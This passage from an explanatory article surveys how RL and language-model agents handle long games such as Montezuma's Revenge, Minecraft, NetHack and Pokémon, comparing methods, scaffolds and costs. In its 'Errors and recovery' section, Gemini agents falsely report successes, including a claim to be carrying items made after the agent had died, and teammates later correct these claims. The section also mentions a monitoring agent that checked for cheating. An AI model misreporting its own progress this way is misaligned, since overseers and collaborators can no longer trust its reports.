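The agents rarely finished that level, however. It has four keys and six doors, and opening a door uses up a key. The last room lies behind two locked doors, so the player has to leave two easier doors shut and save the keys. Opening a door earns points at once, but the benefit of saving a key comes only much later. Burda and colleagues conclude that their bonus is enough for exploring the effects of short-term choices, but not for coordinating decisions over a long time.

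### Starting from saved states

Salimans and Chen made exploration easier by letting the agent start partway through the game. They recorded one game of about 15 minutes, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes, and scored 71,500 points. The agent began each attempt from a game state saved during this recording, at first close to the end, but did not imitate the recorded play. Once at least 20% of attempts matched the score the recording earned from that point on, the researchers' program moved the starting point slightly earlier. By the end of training, the agent was playing from the beginning.

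A toy problem shows why starting near the reward helps. Suppose an agent must make $N$ correct choices in a row between two actions, and any mistake sends it back to the start. An agent acting at random needs on the order of $2^N$ steps to reach the reward once. If it instead starts one choice from the end, it finds the reward almost immediately. Moving the starting point back one choice at a time then adds only one new choice to learn at each stage, so the total number of steps grows roughly as $N^2$. For 20 choices, that is about 400 steps instead of a million.

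The agent scored 74,500 after 50 billion frames of training on 128 GPUs over two weeks. But with sticky actions, its average fell to about 10,000, so much of its skill depended on the game behaving predictably. The method also worked much less well on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall, and training was too expensive to repeat often enough to measure how consistent the results were.

Go-Explore, published as a preprint in 2019, finds its own starting points. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) argues that earlier agents failed because they lost track of promising places or random exploration diverted them on the way back. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the states it has reached, grouping similar-looking screens together. It picks an archived state, restores the game to that state, takes 100 random actions and archives any new states it reaches. If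 it finds a better route to a known state, that route replaces the old one.

This search produces a list of actions that works only if the game responds exactly the same way each time. The researchers therefore used the best routes as demonstrations and trained a policy on them with a modified version of Salimans and Chen's method, this time with sticky actions.

| Method | Help allowed beyond the screen and score | Montezuma's Revenge score |
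|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | None | 2,497 |
| Random network distillation | None | 8,152 |
| Single demonstration | One recorded game, restored states | 74,500 (about 10,000 with sticky actions) |
| Go-Explore | Restored states | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore with game knowledge | Restored states; room, position, keys and level | 1,731,645 |
| Go-Explore without restored states | Room, position, keys and level | 97,728 |

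The highest score is above the human world record of 1.2 million and about 40 times the score of the version that grouped states by appearance alone. The only information the researchers added was which room the agent was in, its position, the keys it held and the level. They used this to specify which differences between screens the agent should remember, without telling it what to do, and this made the search far more efficient.

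Restoring saved states isn't enough on its own. *Go-Explore*, the 2019 preprint, notes that UCT, a well-known method that searches ahead through possible moves, scored 0 on the game. Restoring them isn't essential either, since the agent in the last row of the table had to play its way back to each archived state and still scored far more than an average person.

A simulated robot arm provided a cleaner test of the same idea. The arm had to put an object on a chosen shelf and earned a reward only when it succeeded. PPO found no rewards in a billion frames. An agent with a novelty bonus also found none, even though it had the same description of the arm and object as Go-Explore and 50 times as many frames. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves, and the policies trained on those routes succeeded in 99% of trials. The description alone therefore can't explain Go-Explore's success.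 According to the researchers, the agent with the bonus failed because it couldn't reliably return to states where it was gripping the object.

### Novelty in Minecraft

An archive of places is less useful in Minecraft, where each attempt begins in a new world. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) instead rewarded their agent for obtaining new items. The researchers' program assigned the agent items to obtain, and the agent earned a bonus for each item it hadn't yet held in that attempt. Performance improved further when the bonus covered only items the agent couldn't already obtain reliably.

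The program also chose which items to ask for, favouring those on which the agent's success rate was changing fastest. The agent learns nothing new from being asked for items it always obtains or never obtains. This method is called an automatic curriculum. Together with the adjusted bonus, it led to much faster learning and far better performance than asking for items uniformly at random.

A curriculum adds a component to the basic setup of an agent, a game and a reward. DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues released in 2023, did not use one.

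### How DreamerV3 learns

DreamerV3's world model trains alongside two other networks: a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a situation, and an actor, which chooses the actions. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the version published in *Nature*, describe the core of the world model as follows:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t).$$

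The vector $h_t$ is a running memory of what has happened, and $a_{t-1}$ is the previous action. While the agent plays, the model compresses the current observation $x_t$ into a short code $z_t$. It also learns to predict that code from memory alone, producing $\hat z_t$. Once the predictions are good, the model can continue without the game by feeding each prediction back into its memory and choosing another action. Other parts of the model predict the reward and whether the episode has ended.

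The actor and critic learn from these imagined sequences. Each sequence starts from a real moment in the agent's stored experience and runs for 16 steps, or 0.8 seconds in Minecraft. That is far too short to chop down a tree at normal speed, let alone find a diamond, so the critic estimates the value of everything that would come after the sequence ends.

To see how, let $v_t$ be the critic's estimate at step $t$ and let $T$ be the last imagined step. The training target is

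$$R_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\bigl[(1-\lambda)v_t + \lambda R_{t+1}\bigr], \qquad R_T = v_T,$$

where $c_t$ is 0 if the episode has ended and 1 otherwise, and $\lambda = 0.95$ sets how much weight goes to the imagined future rather than the critic's current estimate. Suppose the critic has learned that standing beside iron ore with a stone pickaxe usually leads to a reward. An imagined sequence that ends there gets a high final value, even if it contains no reward. The critic then raises its estimate for the situation 16 steps earlier, which in turn can serve as the valuable end of another sequence. In this way, value spreads backwards through situations that no single sequence could connect.

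Discounting limits how far back the value of a reward spreads, because a reward a few thousand steps away adds almost nothing to the critic's estimate. The critic can link one milestone to the next but would have great difficulty linking a diamond to the first tree, so the rewards for the milestones in between matter a great deal.

DreamerV3's actor practises on sequences predicted by its world model. During play, it picks an action from the current situation without using the model to look ahead, whereas chess programs search through possible moves before making one.

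Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 with the same settings on more than 150 tasks, including robot control and Atari games. One difficulty is that rewards vary widely in size and frequency across tasks. An algorithm that rescales all rewards to a standard size will amplify random noise when rewards are rare. DreamerV3 scales down large returns but leaves small ones unchanged, so the agent keeps exploring until it finds a reward worth pursuing.

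### The Minecraft test

In Hafner and colleagues' version of the diamond task, which gave one point per milestone, episodes lasted up to 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes, and ended early if the agent died. Each of the ten training runs used one GPU for nine days and took 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. This was 12.5 times the practice that the MineRL contests allowed, but less than a hundredth of what the Video PreTraining agent had.

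All ten agents found at least one diamond during training. Hafner and colleagues also trained agents with PPO, IMPALA and Rainbow, three established RL algorithms. Some of these agents got as far as the iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond. Their preprint gives the average scores at the end of training.

| Algorithm | Average score, with one point per milestone | Runs that found a diamond |
|---|---|---|
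| DreamerV3 | 9.1 | All |
| IMPALA | 7.1 | None |
| Rainbow | 6.3 | None |
| PPO | 5.1 | None |

All ten agents found a diamond during training, but the final success rate was only 0.4% per episode. At that rate, an agent would have a 95% chance of finding at least one diamond within about 750 episodes, and 100 million steps contain at least 2,777. All ten agents could therefore find a diamond at some point while failing in nearly every episode.

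DreamerV3 was also much less reliable than the Video PreTraining agent, which found diamonds about 50 times as often even though its attempts were a third as long and its interface was harder to use. DreamerV3's achievement was finding diamonds without any recordings of human play, using a single GPU.

### How much of the solution the researchers supplied

DreamerV3 had plenty of human help, even though it didn't learn from recordings of people playing. The milestone rewards guided it along the route, and crafting took a single action. The agent also received an exact count of every item it carried and a record of the most it had held of each item so far, which showed which milestones it had already reached.

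The biggest change was speeding up block-breaking so that it takes only a few steps. At normal speed, breaking a log takes 60 steps, and an agent choosing at random among its 25 actions would have about a $10^{-84}$ chance of holding down the right one for that long. Hafner and colleagues argue that learning to keep a button pressed is not what makes Minecraft an interesting challenge, and that an agent could learn to repeat actions in other ways.

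That choice is reasonable for a study of learning algorithms, but it matters for forecasting because an agent without human recordings could not have begun the task through the ordinary interface. Baker and colleagues found this with their randomly initialised agent.

The algorithms that Hafner and colleagues compared with DreamerV3 also had the milestones, the fast block-breaking and the crafting actions, and still found no diamonds. The researchers had also tuned those algorithms, while DreamerV3 ran with its default settings. So this help alone was not enough to solve the task, at least within 100 million steps.

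The reply shows that DreamerV3 made better use of the help, but not whether it could have succeeded without it. Hafner and colleagues report no runs without milestone rewards. A reported result from another game suggests that removing these rewards would hurt performance. Training for Amber Eye, an engine that plays the card game Slay the Spire, stalled when only wins earned a reward and worked once progress also earned one.

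The comparison also gave each algorithm the same amount of play but different amounts of computation. DreamerV3 trains on each stored experience many times, and Hafner and colleagues note that their PPO implementation runs about ten times faster unless the game itself limits the speed. With the same computing power, PPO might have trained on far more play. WinOrGoHome's PPO agent found diamonds with 25 times as many frames as DreamerV3, although its designers also gave it more help.

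### What the world model contributed

DreamerV3 differs from the other algorithms in more than its world model, so the Minecraft scores alone can't show that the world model caused the difference in scores. An ablation, in which researchers disable part of a system to see what it contributes, gives more direct evidence.

The world model learns partly by reconstructing what the agent saw and partly by predicting rewards and values. Hafner and colleagues blocked one of these learning signals at a time from shaping the model's internal codes and compared the results on 14 tasks. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction. Blocking the reward and value signals did less damage, although many earlier RL algorithms rely entirely on them.

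This makes sense when rewards are sparse. A Minecraft episode offers at most twelve milestone rewards in 36,000 steps, but every step supplies an image of 12,288 numbers. Before it has earned any reward, an agent that learns to reconstruct and predict those images can discover that trees stay put and blocks break. The result is an average over varied tasks, though, so it is better evidence about the method in general than about how DreamerV3 found diamonds.

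A good model of the game doesn't guarantee good exploration. On Montezuma's Revenge, DreamerV3 scored 1,852, slightly below the 2,368 of the PPO agent it was compared with and far below Go-Explore. On BSuite, a collection of small diagnostic tests, it scored 0.01 out of 1 for exploration, while a version of DQN designed to explore scored 0.68. DreamerV3 has no bonus for novelty and no archive of places to return to, so it depends on finding the next reward by chance. In Minecraft, the milestones were apparently close enough together for that to work.

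### Dreamer 4: learning from recordings alone

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, a successor that tackled the diamond task without the easier interface. It sees only the screen and controls the game with a mouse and keyboard. It also never practises in the real game during training. Its developers were interested in settings such as robotics, where letting a half-trained agent learn by trial and error can be slow or dangerous.

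They used 2,541 hours of the paid play that OpenAI had recorded for Video PreTraining, keeping a tenth of it for evaluation. Training had three stages:

1. The world model learned to predict video from past frames and the player's actions.
2. The researchers added outputs for actions and rewards, and trained them on recordings of 20 subtasks, such as mining a log or placing a furnace. At this point the agent was imitating people.
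3. The agent practised the subtasks inside the world model by RL. As with Video PreTraining, a penalty discouraged it from drifting too far from the imitation policy.

The researchers then tested the agent in 1,000 real 60-minute games, each starting in a random world with no items. The agent found a diamond in 0.7% of the games.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
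| Video PreTraining, imitation only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Imitation from scratch | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, starting from Gemma 3 | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, starting from the world model | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Dreamer 4, with imagined practice | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Gemma 3 is a general-purpose model pretrained on images and text. It gave the agent a large advantage over starting from scratch, but the world model, which was trained only on Minecraft, gave it a larger one.

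Dreamer 4 obtained seven diamonds in 1,000 games, which is compatible with a true success rate of between about 0.3% and 1.4%. The iron pickaxe results are stronger evidence that imagined practice helped. Dreamer 4 made about 290 iron pickaxes, while the same agent before this practice made 169. In the games where it made one, Dreamer 4 took an average of 13.3 minutes, compared with 17.0 for the earlier agent.

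Most of the gain came before any RL, however. Starting from the world model instead of from scratch raised the iron pickaxe rate from 0.6% to 16.9%. Some of this may be due to extra data, because the world model had trained on all the recordings in the training set, while the agent that started from scratch saw only the parts relevant to the subtasks. Even so, learning to predict the game seems to have been at least as useful as practising inside the world model.

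### The sequence of prompts

During the test, the researchers' program gave Dreamer 4 a fixed sequence of 25 prompts, each naming a subtask and how many times to do it, so the agent didn't have to work out the route to a diamond. The sequence began with ten logs and 20 planks, later included three pieces of iron ore and eight blocks of stone, and ended with mining diamonds indefinitely. Earlier agents had trouble with quantities because they had to discover for themselves that they needed more than one log.

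Hafner and colleagues also tested the imitation agents without subtask prompts. For the agent that started from the world model, removing the prompts cut the success rate from 89.4% to 38.4% for stone pickaxes and from 16.9% to 0.1% for iron pickaxes. This change was larger than the one from imagined practice. The researchers name discovering such subgoals automatically as a direction for future work.

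The prompts complicate the comparison with Video PreTraining, OpenAI's imitation agent. Dreamer 4 far outperformed it with about a hundredth of the data, but OpenAI's agent had no list of subtasks to follow. A fairer comparison is between OpenAI's agent and the other imitation agents that had no prompts. The one trained from scratch on the paid recordings made stone pickaxes in 8.8% of games, while OpenAI's made none, so recordings with real key presses seem to have been more useful than a much larger collection of labelled web video.

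The comparison also leaves out OpenAI's best agent, which went on to practise in the real game and finds diamonds far more often than Dreamer 4. Dreamer 4 is still the stronger result for learning from recordings alone.

Once it had an iron pickaxe, Dreamer 4 went on to get a diamond in only about 2.4% of games, compared with roughly a quarter for both the Video PreTraining agent and the paid players. Lack of time can't explain the gap, because Dreamer 4 typically had more than 45 minutes left. Part of the reason may be its short memory, which holds only the last 9.6 seconds of play and so keeps no record of which tunnels it searched before then.

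### How accurate the imagined game was

An agent that practises in a flawed imitation of a game can learn tricks that fail in the real game. To test Dreamer 4's world model of Minecraft, its developers had a person use a mouse and keyboard to attempt 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14. In Oasis, an earlier model, the player completed five, partly because the model filled in large structures that nobody had built. Dreamer 4's model still made mistakes with the inventory, where items sometimes became unclear or changed over time.

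The model also needed surprisingly few recordings with key presses. One version trained on all the video but received the player's actions for only 100 hours of it. By one measure of image accuracy, it gained 85% as much from those actions as another version gained from the full set, and by a second measure it gained just as much. It also learned to predict the effects of actions, although less accurately, in parts of the game where it had seen video but no actions.

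This resembles Video PreTraining's finding that a model can learn to infer key presses from a small set of labelled recordings. In both cases, most of the knowledge came from unlabelled video, and the expensive labelled data mainly connected that knowledge to the controls.

### Learning without a world model

Craftax-classic is a two-dimensional survival game in which the player gathers resources and makes tools. Researchers use it to test how far a world model can reduce the need for play in the actual game. In *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that earned 67.4% of the maximum reward after one million steps. DreamerV3 earned 53.2% after the same number of steps, and human players earned 65.0%.

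Their world model was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The researchers first built a strong agent without a world model and gave it a new policy network. After a warm-up period, they trained it on a mixture of real and imagined play. They also changed how the world model represents images and predicts the next step. The lead over DreamerV3 reflects all of these changes, including those unrelated to the world model.

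An agent that can practise for long enough may not need a world model. On Craftax, the larger game that Craftax-classic accompanies, ordinary RL has reportedly reached 71% of the maximum return after 20 billion steps. That is 20,000 times as much practice as Dedieu and colleagues allowed, though the percentages aren't directly comparable because the games differ. A world model is therefore most valuable when real practice is slow, costly or dangerous, and less valuable when a simulator can generate all the experience the agent needs.

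## Recorded runs by general-purpose language models

Dreamer 4 and the Video PreTraining agent trained extensively on recordings of Minecraft. Since 2023, researchers and hobbyists have had general-purpose language models play long games with no extra training. Few people have repeated these runs often enough to calculate a success rate, so most of the evidence comes from published recordings of single games.

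A recorded run establishes that a particular system can finish a task under particular conditions, and a detailed log shows how. It is much weaker evidence about how often the system would succeed, and selective reporting adds to the problem. If twenty groups each made one attempt with a 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one of them succeeded would be

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64,$$

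and the public would probably hear only about the winner. But a long run also contains hundreds of smaller events, such as deaths, program errors and recoveries, and these give a better idea of how reliable an agent is from one step to the next.

### Voyager's library of programs

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie et al., 2023) connected OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to Minecraft through Mineflayer, the library that the Gemini agents used three years later. GPT-4's weights did not change during play. The system stored what it learned as text, mostly as working programs.

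Voyager runs in a loop that starts by asking GPT-4 to propose a task suited to the player's current inventory, surroundings and past successes. GPT-4 then writes a JavaScript program for the task, Mineflayer runs it, and GPT-4 revises it using the result and any error messages. A separate call to GPT-4 checks whether the player has completed the task. If so, Voyager stores the program in a skill library with a short description of what it does. After four failed rounds, it moves on to a different task. For each new task, Voyager adds the stored programs with the most similar descriptions to the prompt, so a program for fighting one monster can help GPT-4 write a program for fighting another.

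In three runs of 160 rounds each, Voyager made iron tools every time and diamond tools once. Wang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed or replaced. Without the check on whether a task was complete, Voyager found 73% fewer kinds of item. Choosing tasks at random instead of asking GPT-4 reduced the number by 93%, because many random tasks came too early for the player to complete. Voyager's results therefore depended heavily on the scaffold, meaning the software around the model. The researchers had also written helper functions for common jobs such as mining, crafting and smelting.

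### The Gemini agents' setup

Faldor and colleagues kept Voyager's approach of acting through programs but removed most of the Minecraft-specific scaffold. Their four agents received no task list, skill library or helper functions. Each was a copy of the coding agent that Google DeepMind uses for software work, running on the model Gemini 4 Argon. Each agent had its own cloud machine, with tools for editing files, running commands and searching the web.

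An agent acted in the game by writing short JavaScript programs, for example to walk to a set of coordinates and mine all the iron ore nearby. A command-line tool sent each program to the agent's character and waited for it to finish or reach a time limit the agent chose. The tool then printed the program's output, which might include the character's position, health and inventory, or an error message. The agent read this and wrote its next program. Each character had a program running only about 40% of the time, and the game didn't pause while the agents read and thought.

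A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a run this long each agent had to condense its history from time to time. To keep important information, it could write notes to a private memory or to one the whole team shared. The agents used the shared memory to record lessons about their tools and the locations of chests, portals and dangers. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting function and explained how to avoid it. All four agents later wrote programs that included a helper function with the fix, 655 programs in total.

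The team kept 42 such helper functions available between programs, including one that kept a character afloat in water. In effect, the agents built their own version of Voyager's skill library. Their general instructions were to build reusable tools and record lessons, without specifying which ones.

### From an empty inventory to the stronghold

The run began in a randomly generated world on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage than on Normal and hunger can't kill a player. Ten minutes in, one agent proposed a division of labour in the game's chat, and another replied with a different plan within a minute. One agent went looking for food and beds, another looked for diamonds, a third smelted iron and made tools, and the fourth prepared a portal to the Nether, a dangerous second dimension. They lit the portal after 1 hour and 42 minutes, by which time they also had iron tools and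 diamonds. No entry in the 2019 contest had obtained a diamond.

Players need twelve Eyes of Ender to reach the dragon, and they make them from ender pearls and blaze powder. Endermen, the tall creatures that drop the pearls, teleport towards anyone who looks at them. The agents built shelters with ceilings two blocks high, too low for an Enderman to enter, and let the Endermen come to them. After five and a half hours, the agents had 15 pearls.

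Blaze powder was harder to get, and bringing it home took more than six hours. One agent burned to death while carrying twelve portions, and a flying monster called a Ghast destroyed a pile of dropped items with a fireball. After the fireball, one agent posted a rule for the team, and two minutes later another posted the cause of the loss and a fix.

The twelve eyes fit into a portal in an underground stronghold, which players have to find first. An eye thrown into the air flies towards the nearest stronghold, so one throw gives a direction but no distance. One agent threw eyes from two different places, recorded each eye's position every 50 milliseconds and calculated where the two lines met. If the throws started at points $P_1$ and $P_2$ on the map and the eyes flew in directions $u_1$ and $u_2$, the lines meet where

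$$P_1 + t_1 u_1 = P_2 + t_2 u_2.$$

This gives one equation for each map coordinate, enough to solve for the two unknown distances $t_1$ and $t_2$. One of the throws started at $(17.5, -164.5)$ and had direction $(0.324, -0.946)$. The calculated crossing point was $(432, -1376)$, about 1,280 metres along that line. The portal room was at $(463, -1406)$, 43 metres from the estimate.

Human players use the same trick, and it was probably in the model's training data. The agent still had to implement it with Mineflayer and get a usable answer from noisy measurements of a moving object.

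On the way to the stronghold, the agent carrying all twelve eyes drowned 8 metres from a teammate. Items that a dead player drops disappear after a few minutes. Two agents sent the teammate the exact location and the time left, and it picked them up with two and a half minutes to spare. The agents opened the portal to the End, the dragon's dimension, 13 hours and 17 minutes into the run.

### The healing crystals

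The fight in the End took nearly 14 hours, about half of the run. The dragon killed the agents 69 times. Between attempts, they read the dragon's internal state through Mineflayer, including a number for its current phase of behaviour, and wrote rules such as approaching it only while it was perched. When the dragon got stuck, all four agents deliberately jumped to their deaths in the void. This left the End empty, so the game unloaded it and reset the dragon.

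About 21 hours into the run, one agent pointed out that ten crystals on top of tall obsidian pillars kept restoring the dragon to full health. The agent also worked out that they could destroy the crystals without a pickaxe by stacking dirt beside a pillar to climb it, punching the crystal, and digging back down by hand. The team spent the next four hours and forty minutes destroying all ten. The dragon died 39 minutes later. The agent that landed the final blow had 2.5 of its 20 health points left.

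The advice to destroy the crystals before fighting the dragon appears in ordinary Minecraft guides, but the message about the crystals came more than seven hours after the portal opened. The model most likely knew this from its training data and failed to apply it. If so, a quiz about Minecraft would have been a poor predictor of how quickly the agents could finish the game.

### Errors and recovery

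About 22% of the 2,783 programs ended in an error. If errors were independent, a sequence of ten programs would run without an error only about 8% of the time, so the agents couldn't have finished by executing a long plan flawlessly. They succeeded because they usually noticed their mistakes and most were recoverable. There were 605 deaths, and each player died about once every 11 minutes on average.

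Some errors were false reports. One agent's program falsely announced a success in the chat, and the agent withdrew the claim two minutes later. Another agent burned to death and one second later reported that it was bringing back twelve portions of blaze powder. A teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. A team that shares notes can spread mistakes as easily as discoveries, so corrections like these matter a lot over a full day.

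The evidence that the agents won is strong. The server log contains the achievement for killing the dragon, and Faldor and colleagues recorded every program and its output. None of the programs used server commands, which could have produced items or moved a player directly. A fifth Gemini agent watched for cheating and found none, and the researchers found none in the sample of logs they reviewed.

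It is less certain that the agents never looked anything up. They had a web search tool, but none of their game programs made a network request, and neither their chat nor the fifth agent's report mentions a web source. This indirect evidence suggests that they relied on the model's own knowledge.

### The dragon kill and its price

The four players made about 24,000 calls to the model before the dragon died. These calls used 1.35 billion input tokens, or fragments of text, and produced 16 million output tokens. Faldor and colleagues estimate the cost at $520 at the model's introductory price, or $1,040 at its standard price. At the lower price, an hour of play cost about $4.80 per agent, compared with the $20 an hour that OpenAI paid people to play for Video PreTraining. The estimate excludes what Google DeepMind spent on training the model.

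The agents' time also looks respectable by human standards, but they played on Easy and worked as a team of four, for a total of 109 player-hours. Human players report a median of 45 hours to finish the game, although the record for a random world is under seven minutes.

Mineflayer also helped the agents considerably. It came with a plugin that planned routes around obstacles, and the agents did not have to recognise a tree in an image, find their way by sight or aim with a mouse. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge this help, along with the model's prior knowledge of the game and the limits of a single run.

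Two community projects had already reported killing the dragon in September 2026, and both gave their agents help that Faldor and colleagues did not provide. In the first, on September 15, a single agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 used 37 high-level Minecraft tools, but it played on Normal difficulty and so faced more dangerous monsters than the Gemini team did. The second project paired a planning model with another that selected actions. Its agent played on Peaceful, where most hostile monsters don't appear, in a fixed world that speedrunners use.

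Faldor and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first end-to-end autonomous completion of Minecraft by AI agents. Whether it was first depends on how much using a ready-made tool counts against autonomy. For forecasting, the order matters less than that at least three groups with different setups killed the dragon within about a month. A lucky run is therefore unlikely to explain all three results, though none of the setups has a measured success rate.

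### A setback with ordinary computer controls

In September 2026, the testing company Vals AI had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play Minecraft for 141 hours using ordinary computer controls. The Tom's Hardware article *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that the model got further than any other AI system in the test. It collected valuable items for the end of the game and put them all in one chest. A Creeper, a monster that explodes, then destroyed the chest and the model's bed.

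The bed set where the character would reappear after dying. With both gone, the model had lost most of its progress, and Vals AI wrote in its commentary on the run, "It all went downhill from here." The model later spent several hours growing potatoes.

Tom's Hardware describes the potato farming as a lapse in motivation, but there are simpler explanations. A player with nothing needs food, so farming is a reasonable way to start again. A model that has lost track of its larger plan may also keep repeating an activity that works. The article gives no evidence that would distinguish between these explanations.

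This run and the Gemini run involved similar amounts of play, 141 and 109 player-hours, but they differed in too many ways for us to attribute the different outcomes to the controls. The Gemini run used a team of agents, another model and a different interface. We can still compare how each setup coped with a disaster. When a Gemini agent drowned with all twelve Eyes of Ender, a teammate was close enough to rescue the Eyes. GPT-6 Astra had put its items in one place and had no teammate to help it recover.

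tbreak, a technology news site, reports that GPT-6 Astra has also completed every test chamber of Portal, a puzzle game in which the player moves between linked openings in walls and floors. The setup gave the model screenshots and its exact coordinates, and paused the game whenever the model was thinking. The run cost $571 in model use, and the whole experiment took almost 24 hours, including about two hours of active play. Pausing removes the need for quick reactions, so this run is better evidence about planning and spatial reasoning than about playing in real time.

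### NetHack, where death is final

The Gemini agents could keep playing after hundreds of deaths, but a NetHack player who dies once must start again from the beginning in a new dungeon. To win this dungeon game, which is drawn with text characters, the player descends through many randomly generated levels, takes the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom and carries it back up. The player must then cross several more worlds and offer the amulet at the right altar, which players call ascending. Hambro and colleagues, who wrote up the NetHack Challenge held at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, estimated that a winning game takes hundreds of thousands of steps.

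The NetHack contest allowed both hand-written programs and agents that learned by training. The hand-written programs scored much higher, but no entry came close to winning the game. NetHack's rules are intricate but explicit, so an expert can code many of them directly, such as when to pray or which corpses are safe to eat. An RL agent has to learn them from its own deaths, which is a severe case of the credit assignment problem.

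Programs had won NetHack before the contest. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, count two bots that had ascended by 2020, both on an earlier version of the game. One of them, *SWAGGINZZZ*, ascended in 2019. Its makers used a cluster of rented computers to predict the game's random numbers. A person played the first six minutes to find a fountain, then the bot took over and finished about a minute later. The whole game lasted 2,087 turns. NetHack's developers soon closed the loophole. The win shows that finishing a game doesn't always require the abilities the game is supposed to test.

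The first known NetHack win by a language model came on September 21, 2026. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra won as a dwarven Valkyrie after 37,140 turns on Hardfought, a public server that keeps its own record of each game. It was the model's third attempt, and its first had come close to winning.

In January, Kenny wrote about building a NetHack scaffold by hand. The models tested at that time struggled, and Kenny believed then that success would require a carefully designed interface. In September, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own scaffold, and Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the code. The model read the game as terminal text with some added structure, and could send several actions at once. Helper programs handled tedious tasks, and the model kept its long-term notes in files rather than in one long conversation.

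The model could also consult NetHack's source code, which contains the exact rules for every monster and item. This is a big advantage over a new player, but experts often know the source too. Ryan and colleagues call reading it practically a rite of passage for enthusiasts. Knowing the rules is also not enough to win. Kenny notes that a model can explain a particular monster or resistance well and then fail to use that knowledge in play, as the Gemini agents seem to have done with the crystals.

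A first win on the third attempt is compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 84%. The near miss on the first attempt makes the bottom of that range less plausible. The Valkyrie is also one of the easier characters to win with, and Ryan and colleagues describe earlier wins by bots and AI systems, including this one, as narrow escapes that depended partly on lucky dungeons. Even so, the progress between January and September was substantial, regardless of how much came from the newer model and how much from the scaffold that the model wrote.

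### Searching from saved states

Ryan and colleagues work for Antithesis, which sells bug-finding software. In November 2026 they reported that their system could find a winning sequence of moves within five minutes for nearly 80% of NetHack seeds, the numbers that determine how each random dungeon turns out. The median time for the solved seeds was under two minutes. They say the method works for any type of character.

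The system runs a program deterministically, so it can return to an earlier game state and try something else, as Go-Explore did in Montezuma's Revenge. People or AI agents describe part of a strategy, and an automatic search fills in the rest.

Like the saved starting points in Montezuma's Revenge, this keeps the difficulty from multiplying with each step. In a task of twelve steps that each succeed half the time, a player who must start over after every failure needs an average of $2^{13} - 2 = 8{,}190$ attempts at individual steps, while one who can resume from the last success needs an average of 24.

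The 80% figure can't be compared with GPT-6 Astra's one win in three attempts. Antithesis's system can lose any number of games before it finds a winning sequence, and those losses don't count against it. GPT-6 Astra had to survive each dungeon on the first try, on a server where it couldn't undo anything. Antithesis also has a commercial reason to present NetHack as a victory for its product. Still, its result shows that an agent's ability to finish a long task can depend as much on whether it can undo mistakes as on how well it plays.

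### The Pokémon runs

Pokémon is much more forgiving than NetHack, because a player who loses a battle just loses some money and has to walk back. In the Game Boy titles Red, Blue and Crystal, the player explores towns and caves, trains a team of creatures and defeats a series of gym leaders before facing the final champions. Language models have struggled mainly to find their way around and to remember what they have already tried over hundreds of hours.

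In February 2025 Anthropic began streaming its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red. The model had won three of the eight gym badges in Anthropic's own tests, while an earlier Claude had failed to leave the house where the game starts. Three months later Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, using a scaffold built by Joel Zhang, an engineer outside Google. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 finished Red and Crystal the same year on another independent project, the livestream GPT Plays Pokémon.

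| Model | Game | Effort to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Blue | 813 hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | Blue | About 406 hours |
| o3 | Red | 18,184 steps |
| GPT-5 | Red | 6,470 steps |
| o3 | Crystal | 27,040 steps |
| GPT-5 | Crystal | 9,517 steps |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Crystal | About 424 hours |
| GPT-5.1 | Crystal | 108 hours |

A step is one turn, in which the model can press several buttons. Hours and steps measure different things because a slow model may take few steps but many hours.

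These runs depended heavily on the scaffolds. Zhang's software read information about the map and the player's team from the game's memory and passed it to Gemini as text, so the model didn't have to rely on the screen alone. The software also kept a record of explored areas and let Gemini call on specialised copies of itself to plan routes or solve boulder-pushing puzzles. The OpenAI models also received data from the game's memory and kept notes.

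Google DeepMind's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 says that when the model's history grew beyond about 100,000 tokens, it still tended to repeat old actions instead of forming new plans. Prior knowledge of the game, which usually helps, also misled the model into looking for a cup of tea that the player needs in a later remake but that doesn't exist in the original.

The table's one fairly good comparison between models is between GPT-5 and o3, which played on scaffolds by the same developer. GPT-5 needed about a third as many steps as o3 in both Red and Crystal. Each model finished each game only once in this comparison, but the similar ratio in both games makes luck a less likely explanation.

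GPT-5.1 finished Crystal in about a quarter of the time Gemini 3 Pro took, but this gap is harder to interpret because the two models used different scaffolds. Gemini 2.5 Pro halved its time in Blue between its first and second runs after Zhang revised the scaffold. When GPT-5.1 finished Crystal, nobody had compared all the leading models under the same conditions, because the developers of the main Pokémon projects each had free access to only one company's models and full games on a shared scaffold would have been expensive. By the launch of GPT-6 Astra in 2026, the AI engineering newsletter Latent Space was listing Pokémon among the typical subjects of launch demonstrations.

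## Which ingredients mattered

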